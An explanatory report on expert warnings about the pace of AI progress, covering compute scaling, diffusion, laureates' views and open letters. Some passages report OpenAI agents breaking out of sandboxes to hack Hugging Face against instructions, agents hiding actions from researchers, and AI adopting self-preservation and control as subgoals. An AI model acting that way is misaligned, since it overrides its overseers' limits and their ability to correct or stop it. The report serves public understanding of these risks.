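# Expert Warnings About the Pace of AI Progress

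## What people mean by the pace of AI progress

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to two pioneers of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Nearly all systems now called AI come from this branch. After the award, Ellen Moons, chair of the Nobel Committee for Physics, told a press conference in Stockholm in October 2024 that machine learning had enormous benefits but that "its rapid development has also raised concerns about our future" (*Nobel Prize in Physics Awarded for Breakthroughs in Machine Learning*, Scientific American, 2024).

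Such warnings have since become common. Heads and employees of AI companies, scientists, economists and public figures have said that AI is advancing fast enough to endanger people's control over their own future, and some of them say it could lead to human extinction. Other researchers of equal standing disagree. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good part of it arises because people use "pace" and related words to mean several different things.

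Moons did not specify in this sentence whether AI systems were rapidly becoming more able or people were rapidly putting them to use, although her next sentence, on humanity's responsibility for "using this new technology in a safe and ethical way", suggests she meant use. She did not say how she measured "rapid", or whether development at half the speed would have worried anyone less. On a strict reading, she reported that concerns exist and made no forecast of her own.

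### Frontier models and why computing power matters

Most warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions on many subjects, whereas older systems did one job, such as ranking search results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make these models. A model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units with adjustable connections. During training, the developer feeds it examples, and an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections when its output is wrong. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand, and even the developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able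 to do.

Training takes an enormous number of calculations, so computing power ("compute") limits what a developer can attempt. More compute lets the developer train a larger network on more data, and researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and its compute, size and training data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the models that use the most is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate it rises 125-fold in three years and more than 3,000-fold in five. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance, by a factor of two to six each year according to a 2024 estimate. If both figures held, each year's largest training run would be equivalent to 10 to 30 of the previous year's.

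Those are growth rates of inputs, and researchers know of no measure by which a model trained with five times the compute is five times as capable. Models can also improve without more training compute. OpenAI probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. Developers can instead spend compute after training, by letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most with hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. The growth in compute also depends on investors continuing to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and give a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

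Three more terms recur in the warnings. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do what people intend and to act on acceptable values. It is separate from capability, since a system may be able to do what its user wants but do something else. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many people who use the term are thinking of the second case, in which humans survive but no longer decide much.

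### Capabilities, diffusion and social change

The pace of AI progress can mean at least three things. The first is how fast capabilities grow, meaning what AI systems can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The second is how fast people, firms and governments take up the technology in everyday use, which economists call diffusion. The third is how fast society changes as a result, in jobs, productivity or the balance of power between states.

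Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use much the same division to explain expert disagreement in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked. They write that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will change. One expert may therefore predict artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030, while another predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. They add that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

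The gap between the stages can be long. When American factories took up electricity, productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after the first adoption. AI can spread faster than electric motors did because a company can offer new software to the whole world in a day, and people have taken it up quickly. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that the internet had needed around five years to reach the adoption rates AI reached in two. However, the 40% includes even people who use a chatbot only once a week to edit an email. Bengio and colleagues describe very uneven adoption, with programmers taking up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that diagnose as well as doctors in research settings often need three to five more years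 before hospitals use them widely.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for keeping these speeds apart. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four stages: the invention of new methods, the making of products, the decision to adopt them, and the slow rearrangement of work and institutions around them. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title, give an example of each: large language models, an AI code editor, individuals who build simple apps with it, and a world of extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects to take decades.

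A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that the speed of capability growth should worry us less than it does, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Both this argument and the forecast of gradual change are meant to hold however fast models improve, and the guide calls it strange that readers warmed to the original essay after a disappointing product launch.

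That conclusion is persuasive for employment, where millions of firms have to reorganise before much happens, but weaker for dangers that need only one user. Sarma and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability can matter before widespread deployment. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon could cause harm well before half the economy had adopted it. They also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI would help deploy itself, which would make the gaps between the stages shorter than they have been.

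### Speed, level and acceleration

The speed of progress is also different from the level of ability AI reaches. If AI above a certain level is dangerous whenever it arrives, slower progress only postpones the danger, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. If the danger comes from people having too little time to adapt, the same level might be disastrous if AI reaches it in three years but tolerable if it takes thirty.

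On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies called for different kinds of restraint. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". This would cap AI's level of ability, though Altman would let the cap rise as confidence in safety grows. The headline nevertheless presented his worry as one about speed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the same day for a "speed limit" and said that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Such a speed limit would not rule out any level of ability.

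When people say AI progress is speeding up, they can confuse a fast but steady rate with a rising one. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every six months. It grows 16-fold in two years, and because each doubling adds more than the one before, people living through it will feel that progress is speeding up, even though the doubling time stays at six months. In the stricter sense, progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. If it fell to three months in the second year, the measure would grow 64-fold over the two years.

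To tell the two apart, researchers need a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and most tests of AI do not provide one. A rise in score from 40% to 60% may reflect a small improvement or a huge one, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Time horizons, which measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, are one attempt to avoid this problem. The answer may also differ by subject. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be general. Developers have targeted those fields, where a computer can check answers and so provide the feedback used in training.

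### Four claims and an inference

Warnings about pace usually combine four factual claims: progress is fast, it has been faster than experts expected, it will speed up further, and it is moving faster than safeguards. All four appear in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) or in the personal comments that some signatories added to it. In the statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing AI development.

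The simplest of these claims is that progress is fast, and it is the one people most often make without saying what they are comparing it with. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI compared AI with its own recent past, writing that within four years people had gone from their first experience of an AI that could understand language to systems with superhuman feats of software engineering and breakthroughs in mathematics. Comparing AI with earlier technologies, or with the time a parliament needs to pass a law, might give different answers about whether progress is fast.

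Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that after a decade in the field she was "surprised again and again" by the technology, however often she revised her predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, left Google in 2023 after concluding that machines might overtake human intelligence much earlier than he and other specialists had thought, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld (2024). Surprise depends on what people expected as well as on how fast AI improves, and even slow progress will surprise someone who expected less. Testing the claim that AI is advancing faster than experts expected therefore requires predictions that they wrote down and dated beforehand. The claim matters because experts who have repeatedly underestimated progress may now be overestimating how much time is left.

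The claim that AI progress will speed up further rests mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that how much this would accelerate progress is hard to predict. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, commented that the pace is already "itself accelerating". That is separate from the claim about the future, because past acceleration could come from a new training method whose gains run out, and progress that had been steady could still change suddenly once machines do the research. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

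Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". This worry is about relative speed, so it could be justified even if AI advanced slowly, as long as safety work advanced more slowly. Developers could close the gap by slowing AI development or speeding up safety work, and Amodei has argued for doing both at once. In *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*, an Associated Press story of September 2026, Choe quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Safeguards also include laws and institutions, which face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects builds up slowly, so governments may choose useless rules if they act early, or act after the harm if they wait for proof.

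People infer from some or all of these claims that humanity's future is in danger. The inference also requires that somebody builds systems capable enough for a failure to be irreversible, that safeguards are still inadequate at that point, and that nobody manages to stop or contain the result. Progress could be fast, surprising and accelerating and still level off before systems become that capable. People can also fear for humanity without making any claim about speed. According to PBS's *AI pioneers John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton win 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024), Hinton told the Nobel press conference that he feared "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control", which gives no date. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, accept that capabilities may continue to advance rapidly but reject the inference, because they think people can keep control of AI through limits outside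 the systems themselves.

### Who speaks, and what they are placed to know

The people who build AI can see unreleased models, failed experiments and how much AI already helps with their own research, so they have better evidence than anyone else about whether progress is speeding up inside the companies. They also have money and careers at stake, which can bias them for or against giving warnings, since a warning about a product's power also advertises it. They have no special insight into society. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who published predictions in 2021 for the years to 2026 and later co-authored *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that most of his predictions about its social effects were wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded to one of them.

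Scientists in other fields, including Moons, can judge whether AI produces good work in their own subject and whether their colleagues rely on it. Those judgments are useful evidence of what AI can do and how widely it has spread, but they give these scientists little insight into the next training run.

Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects that others can check, have often matched or beaten specialists on well-specified questions that resolve soon. No one knows whether this skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Sarma and colleagues note that in one tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument.

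Economists know most about how technologies spread and affect work, and those who are alarmed about AI are often worried about something other than extinction. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures were urging action on the disruption AI might bring. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and a noted sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim that AI was likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That would be a large social change that does not require superintelligence.

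Public figures without technical training can tell us which risks people are willing to run and what a government might be able to do about them. Their signatures draw attention to a warning but add very little evidence that its factual claims are true. Many speakers belong to more than one group, so it helps to ask what each person knows about the particular claim. Hinton spent decades researching neural networks, so his opinion of what they may become able to do deserves weight. The Nobel Prize adds little to that weight, and neither the prize nor his research makes him an expert on how quickly hospitals and courts will change.

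## What prize committees and prize-winning scientists have said

Warnings about AI get much of their authority from prizes. News stories introduce Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate and Yoshua Bengio as a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Ellen Moons's remark in 2024 could suggest that the Nobel committee itself was worried. But the prizes are for discoveries the winners made years before ChatGPT was released, and the winners disagree about what those discoveries have led to.

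### What the 2024 physics prize rewarded

In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honours John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks".

In the early 1980s Hopfield and his colleagues devised a network that stores patterns, such as images, and restores them from damaged copies. Each node of the network can stand for a pixel, with a value s of +1 or −1, and w_ij is the strength of the connection between nodes i and j. Hopfield gave the whole network an energy, a quantity he borrowed from the physics of magnetic atoms:

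E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j, summed over every pair of nodes

Training sets the connections so that the stored images have low energy. Given a distorted image, the network goes through its nodes one by one and flips a node if that would lower the energy. It stops when no flip would lower the energy further, usually at the stored image most like the distorted one. In 1987, Hopfield and a co-author compared this process to a raindrop running downhill, as Scientific American recalled when he won the prize.

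Hinton and his colleagues added chance with the Boltzmann machine, which produces each pattern with a probability that falls exponentially as the pattern's energy rises, a rule from statistical physics. Training adjusts the connections until the machine is likely to produce patterns like the examples it received. Extra "hidden" nodes, which don't represent pixels, let it learn features the examples share, so it can classify images or make new, similar ones.

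Today's frontier models use neither design, though they come from the same line of research. In its announcement, the Academy mentions pace only in passing, when it praises Hinton for helping to start the "current explosive development of machine learning".

### What Nobel officials said about the future

Moons was answering a question about the concerns surrounding machine learning when she commented on its rapid development, according to the Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The longer version of her answer in Scientific American begins with the benefits, such as faster and more reliable medical diagnosis. In the Academy's written announcement, she expressed no concern and said that the laureates' work had "already been of the greatest benefit". When she introduced Hinton at the award ceremony two months later, she described neural networks as powerful tools in research and daily life, according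 to the passages quoted in the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel medal, diploma at Stockholm ceremony*.

The committee's famous warning is one spoken sentence. Moons gave no probability of disaster, described no mechanism by which AI might cause one, and did not ask anybody to slow down. Her position also gave her no special knowledge of the matter. She researches organic solar cells and why they wear out, according to Durf Denken's *Alumnus of the Year Ellen Moons* (2026). She explains there that Alfred Nobel's will still sets the criteria for the prize, and that a physicist qualifies only by inventing or discovering something of great use to humanity. A committee that applies this test has to look back over decades of work and has no reason to study whether the technology is now moving too fast.

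Reporters made the warning sound more official than it was. The Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner (2024) opened with a sentence about why the two men had won, which said that machine learning "creates new threats for humanity". The phrase was the reporter's, and the Academy's citation contains nothing like it.

Astrid Söderbergh Widding, chair of the board of the Nobel Foundation, said in her *Opening address* in December 2024 that only trustful, rule-based international collaboration could manage the "unimaginable consequences" that genetic technologies and AI "may perhaps introduce". The Peace Prize had gone that day to Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and she cited the bomb as a reminder that basic research can also do harm when applied. She did not say that AI was moving too quickly. AI and nuclear weapons were discussed together again in July 2026,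 when a Global Nobel Laureates Assembly met on AI and nuclear war.

In 2024 the chemistry committee gave half of its prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold2, an AI program that predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Johan Åqvist (2024), who presented the prize on the committee's behalf, said nothing about danger in *Award ceremony speech*. His one remark about speed concerned protein research, where progress had been slow for many years before AlphaFold2 "basically cracked the code" in 2020. Scientists had been working on the problem for 50 years, and they now have predicted structures for 200 million proteins. Åqvist treated this sudden jump as good news, which is a fair view of a program that does one job.

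### Why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed

Hinton thinks that large language models really understand what they are saying. In a telephone call on the morning of the award, which the Nobel website published as *Interview* (2024), he said he hoped the prize would make him more credible on this point. He said his opponents were linguists of Noam Chomsky's school, which holds that these models do not process language at all the way people do. If Hinton is right, the models already share something important with human minds, and it is reasonable to ask when they will overtake us. On the Chomskyan view, their fluent text is poor evidence that this will happen soon.

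Accounts of why Hinton left Google in 2023 often mention the pace of AI progress. Semafor's *AI pioneers win Nobel Prize in Physics*, for example, reports that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of the technology's rapid development. He had concluded that machines would overtake people sooner than he once thought. He told the Nobel press conference that Google had acted very responsibly. He also said he regretted some of his research, although in the same circumstances he "would do the same again".

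Hinton made his most careful statement at the Nobel banquet on 10 December 2024, where he separated two kinds of danger. In *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) said that rapid progress "comes with many short-term risks", and gave examples that already existed: echo chambers, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and phishing by criminals. He expected new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets to follow in the near future. He also described a longer-term existential threat, which "will arise when we create digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves". This second danger depends on how capable AI becomes. Speed affects it only through the time available for research on keeping control, which Hinton called urgent, and through companies that put short-term profit ahead of safety.

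By September 2026, Hinton was describing a mechanism in more detail. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which he imagined an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. In this example, a really intelligent system would be safer, because it would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world, and would not get rid of them.

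Hinton fears that AI systems may adopt survival and control as subgoals that no human gave them, because a system pursuing almost any task will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more control over its surroundings. He thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people in order to get things done. In his view, it would be safe if its main concern were human well-being, but the main concern of AI systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

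The argument requires a system that plans over long periods and is capable enough to overcome the people trying to stop it, but not a malicious user or a conscious machine. Hinton gives reasons to think this could happen. His main evidence is that AI agents have already hidden their actions from researchers, but that example can't be used to estimate how probable it is.

Bengio came to a similar view, but only after resisting it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of 8 October, Bengio (2026) says he carried on with his research for a long time and played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were all building something unsafe. He could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time, which he now calls motivated reasoning. The contradiction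 became too much for him when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Bengio's warnings grew more urgent in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents that included the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he told AFP humanity is "losing control" of the technology. He considers autonomous agents the central threat because they can break into computer systems and manipulate people. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions", and say that a race forces them to go on. In November he was still warning that "we're racing towards huge dangers", according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio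 says*.

Pace matters more in Bengio's argument than in Hinton's because Bengio describes a race. Each company may think it safer to slow down but not do so for fear that a rival would get ahead. Bengio is more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which he is first author and which says that progress may level off before 2030. The two views are compatible, since a danger may deserve urgent action even if it is far from certain, but his speeches do not summarize the report.

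### What they want done about it

Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models, and slowing AI down is not his main demand. Several leading companies had backed a slowdown by late September 2026, which he called better than nothing but not good enough. He thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Earlier in September, he had spoken at a closed briefing for US senators. He said one argument that resonated with them compared AI regulation to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe before people can buy them.

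This plan requires the rules to exist before the systems do. Hinton told reporters after the briefing that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In October 2024, he had said that people would have to find out in "the next few years" whether they could deal with the threat at all. He did not show how he arrived at either estimate, and both are best read as statements of urgency rather than predictions that something will happen by a certain date.

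Hinton also admitted in the 2024 *Interview* that he had no remedy. He said everybody knows the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, and only the political will is missing, but people know much less about what will happen with AI or what to do about it. He therefore asked governments to make the large companies spend far more on safety research. He thought the biologists who met at Asilomar to agree on limits for genetic research were a good model, but he expected AI to be harder because it has so many more practical uses.

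Bengio's proposals would restrict the companies more. He wants guardrails like the controls on nuclear arms, with treaties, institutions and democratic safeguards. In his October letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, he asked people who care most about safety to leave the frontier companies.

It is uncertain whether this would help. If the companies depend on a few such people, their departure might slow development or embarrass managers into changing course. It might also leave the most powerful systems with staff who worry less, and remove the people best placed to warn everyone else. Bengio can offer them an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build advanced AI that people can trust. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars.

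### LeCun's case against the alarm

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He was later chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In a *Fortune* interview with LeCun, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) called him the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks.

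The headline of that interview combines two separate answers. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. *'I think he's completely deluded'*, a summary for *The Next Web* (Constantin, 2026), reports the answers separately. LeCun gave a specific reason for the second answer, and someone could accept that reason and still fear extinction.

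LeCun blamed the incidents on bad engineering. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are test environments closed off from other computers. He said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and the incidents were "totally preventable". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of computer security.

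Like LeCun, Hinton thinks the agents were pursuing the goals people had given them, and this is what frightens him. LeCun thinks competent engineers can fix the fault, while Hinton expects containment to get harder as the systems become more capable, because a good planner will look for gaps in it. Bengio disputes LeCun's description, and told the Security Council that the agents had acted "against instructions".

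LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped these agents, but companies may still fail to prevent the next incident. Ma reports that some of the further hacks OpenAI disclosed in September took place after the company had added safeguards. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher also complained about the companies' weak grasp of security, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI might cause "great harm to the world". If the companies building the most capable systems are bad at containing them, people have some reason to worry until the companies improve.

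At a discussion of AI in industry in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to control the speed of development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that today's AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity. He argued that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly repeats knowledge people have already accumulated, and that it depends on what it has learned from data and does not understand the physical world well enough. He expects progress to require a new kind of system that can take in its surroundings and predict what will happen next, as a person does. He also thinks a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and dominate everyone, because AI advances gradually, in one field after another.

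A robot that cannot cope with an unfamiliar kitchen does lack something that most people have, and a fluent answer may only repeat what somebody once wrote. But LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because these skills matter most for AI research. A system that was original only in these two fields might still help to build a successor that was original in others. The exception probably also extends to other fields. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a discovery that is hard to describe as replaying what people already knew.

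The argument from gradual progress also assumes that people will notice each step and respond in time. LeCun seems to take this for granted, perhaps because engineers have managed it with other machines. He told the Seoul audience that AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft if developers set proper safety standards. His reassurance depends on that condition, which puts him closer to Hinton than their public quarrel suggests. Aircraft are safe partly because independent authorities inspect them, and Hinton is asking for independent inspection of AI. The two still disagree about pacing and about how bad the worst outcome could be.

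LeCun also questions the motives of the people who give warnings. He told Forlini that many of them have "an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has given much attention to AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic" and Dario Amodei, who has denied being an adherent, "completely deluded". LeCun doesn't think company heads talk about extinction to advertise their products, because he considers such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Some of the people he has in mind may have an agenda, but that would not make their warnings wrong, and it does not explain why his two fellow winners changed their views.

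Another senior sceptic, Michael I. Jordan, made a similar complaint in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley who now works in Paris. He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said it was very harmful for such ideas to become the dominant way of talking about AI, which he prefers to study as an economic and social phenomenon. He attributes the alarm to 25-year-olds at Silicon Valley companies, many without a background in engineering, who sit together and talk about grand ideas. Hinton, who was 78 at the time, and Bengio, who has been a researcher for decades, do not fit that description, though it may be fair to part of the industry. Calling superintelligence science fiction does not answer them, because it does not identify which step of their argument fails.

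### Laureates who see a tool with two uses

Some scientists take a position between alarm and dismissal, seeing AI as a powerful tool that people can use well or badly. Hopfield compared the field with nuclear energy and work on viruses, which have brought large benefits but can also kill a great many people through accident or malice. Neither comparison depends on AI advancing quickly. Societies have controlled these dangers, with mixed success, by restricting materials, licensing laboratories and inspecting sites, but these measures are harder to apply to software that anyone can copy.

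Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the same point after winning his Nobel Prize in 2024. He told a news conference that AI is "a dual-purpose technology" with extraordinary potential for good but also a potential for harm. Technique's *Unpacking this Year's Nobel Prizes* (2024) connects this with the worry that somebody might use AI to design new viruses or toxic substances. This danger comes from the user, so it calls for controls on who may do what with a model, whereas the existential threat Hinton describes would remain even if every user had good intentions.

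The 2026 laureates in medicine were even more hopeful. Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won for optogenetics, a method of controlling brain cells with light, according to Arab News' *US and German scientists win Nobel medicine prize* (2026). On 6 December 2026, two of the winners said AI could be a new beginning for science, provided researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely. Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026) quotes one as saying AI is "helping us to see what can be done". Nagel added that researchers have to interpret any answer it gives, according to Jornal de Brasília's *IA pode ser "novo começo" para a ciência, dizem ganhadores do Nobel* (2026).

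Deisseroth and Nagel were talking about how AI helps in research, which they know firsthand. Hinton agrees with them about that, and he too expects breakthroughs in health, so their remarks should not be counted as disagreement with him. Their advice to treat AI as a tool assumes that it will remain one, and Hinton and LeCun disagree mainly about whether it will.

### What a laureate's opinion can show

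Testimony of this kind is most informative when somebody changes their mind against their own interest. Hinton gave up a position at Google, and Bengio had to admit that the work he was proudest of might do great harm. Neither had much to gain by this at the time, so they were probably sincere. Both knew the technology well and were surprised by what AI systems had become able to do, which is good evidence that capabilities arrived earlier than two leading specialists had expected.

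It is much weaker evidence about what will happen next. Bengio's confession shows that a leading scientist with access to all the relevant research can deceive himself for years about the risks of his own field. His present view could also contain errors he cannot see, and so could anyone else's. Everyone in the dispute now has something at stake. Bengio leads an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being real, while LeCun's AMI Labs is building the kind of system that he says will have to replace today's language models.

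Hinton has a further reason for trusting his own judgment over that of the majority. He said at the time of the award that for many years only a few people believed in neural networks and everybody else thought them ridiculous to study, "and it turned out we were right." This is true, but it does not favour his side of the argument, because LeCun was also one of those few and is now in the minority among the three prize-winners.

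The three men who shared the Turing Award had done closely related work, followed the same field for decades and seen the same public evidence. If deep knowledge of neural networks were enough to settle how dangerous AI is, they should agree much more than they do. They disagree largely about questions their prize-winning work did not cover, such as whether engineers can contain a system that plans, whether companies in a race will make the effort to do so, and how quickly governments will act. No one has a record of correct predictions about events of this kind, because none has happened. The probability of disaster therefore can't be calculated from the fact that two of the winners are worried and one is not.

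## Joint letters and warnings from AI company staff and public figures

A joint letter can have thousands of signatories, but they all have to accept the same text, so its organisers have to choose between making a strong claim and getting many signatures. Most of the well-known letters about AI also leave it unclear whether the signatories object to the speed of progress or to where it leads.

### Five letters before 2026

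In December 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He thought such a system would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Hawking was a physicist who had done no research on AI, and he gave no date.

A month later he signed a much calmer open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories wrote that AI research was "progressing steadily" and asked for more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. They did not ask anyone to stop their work, which made the letter easy to sign, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did so.

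In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a Future of Life Institute letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand. According to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but the leaders of AI companies did not, except for Elon Musk. None of the leading developers paused, and Musk announced an AI company of his own that July.

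In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. It did not mention speed or propose any policy. Within ten weeks of the call for a six-month pause, company heads who would not support it had publicly agreed that their technology might kill everyone. They may have thought the pause unworkable, but signing a statement of concern also required much less of them.

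Two further letters in the autumn of 2025 asked for limits on what AI may do or become. In September, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning verifiable bans on especially dangerous uses and behaviour. Companies could comply with these bans without slowing development. In October, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories by November and described them as a bipartisan coalition. They included Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

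| Statement | On speed | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Research is "progressing steadily" | More research on robust and beneficial AI | AI researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun; Hawking; Musk |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" | A halt of at least six months to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Musk; hardly any other company leaders |
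| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Nothing | Treat the risk as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | AI could soon far surpass human abilities | International agreement on verifiable limits by the end of 2026 | Over 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Companies aim to build superintelligence within about a decade | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Over 50,000 people within weeks |
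| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Automated research could accelerate progress beyond human control | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies |

### The argument of "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Its signatories, unlike those of the earlier letters, work for the companies whose progress worries them.

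The signatories think the prospect of automated AI research brings "a real risk" that capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the technical and political means of slowing down together do not exist. The signatories' only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those means.

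This is an argument for insurance, so it requires runaway acceleration to be possible but not necessarily likely. It also assumes that the tools would take a long time to build and that their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks. The signatories say little about the drawbacks. An arrangement that could slow AI development across the world would give whoever controlled it a great deal of power, and some opponents of the letter fear international tyranny. The signatories don't describe the tools either, so a reader can't tell whether they mean inspectors in data centres, a treaty with China or a duty to report training runs.

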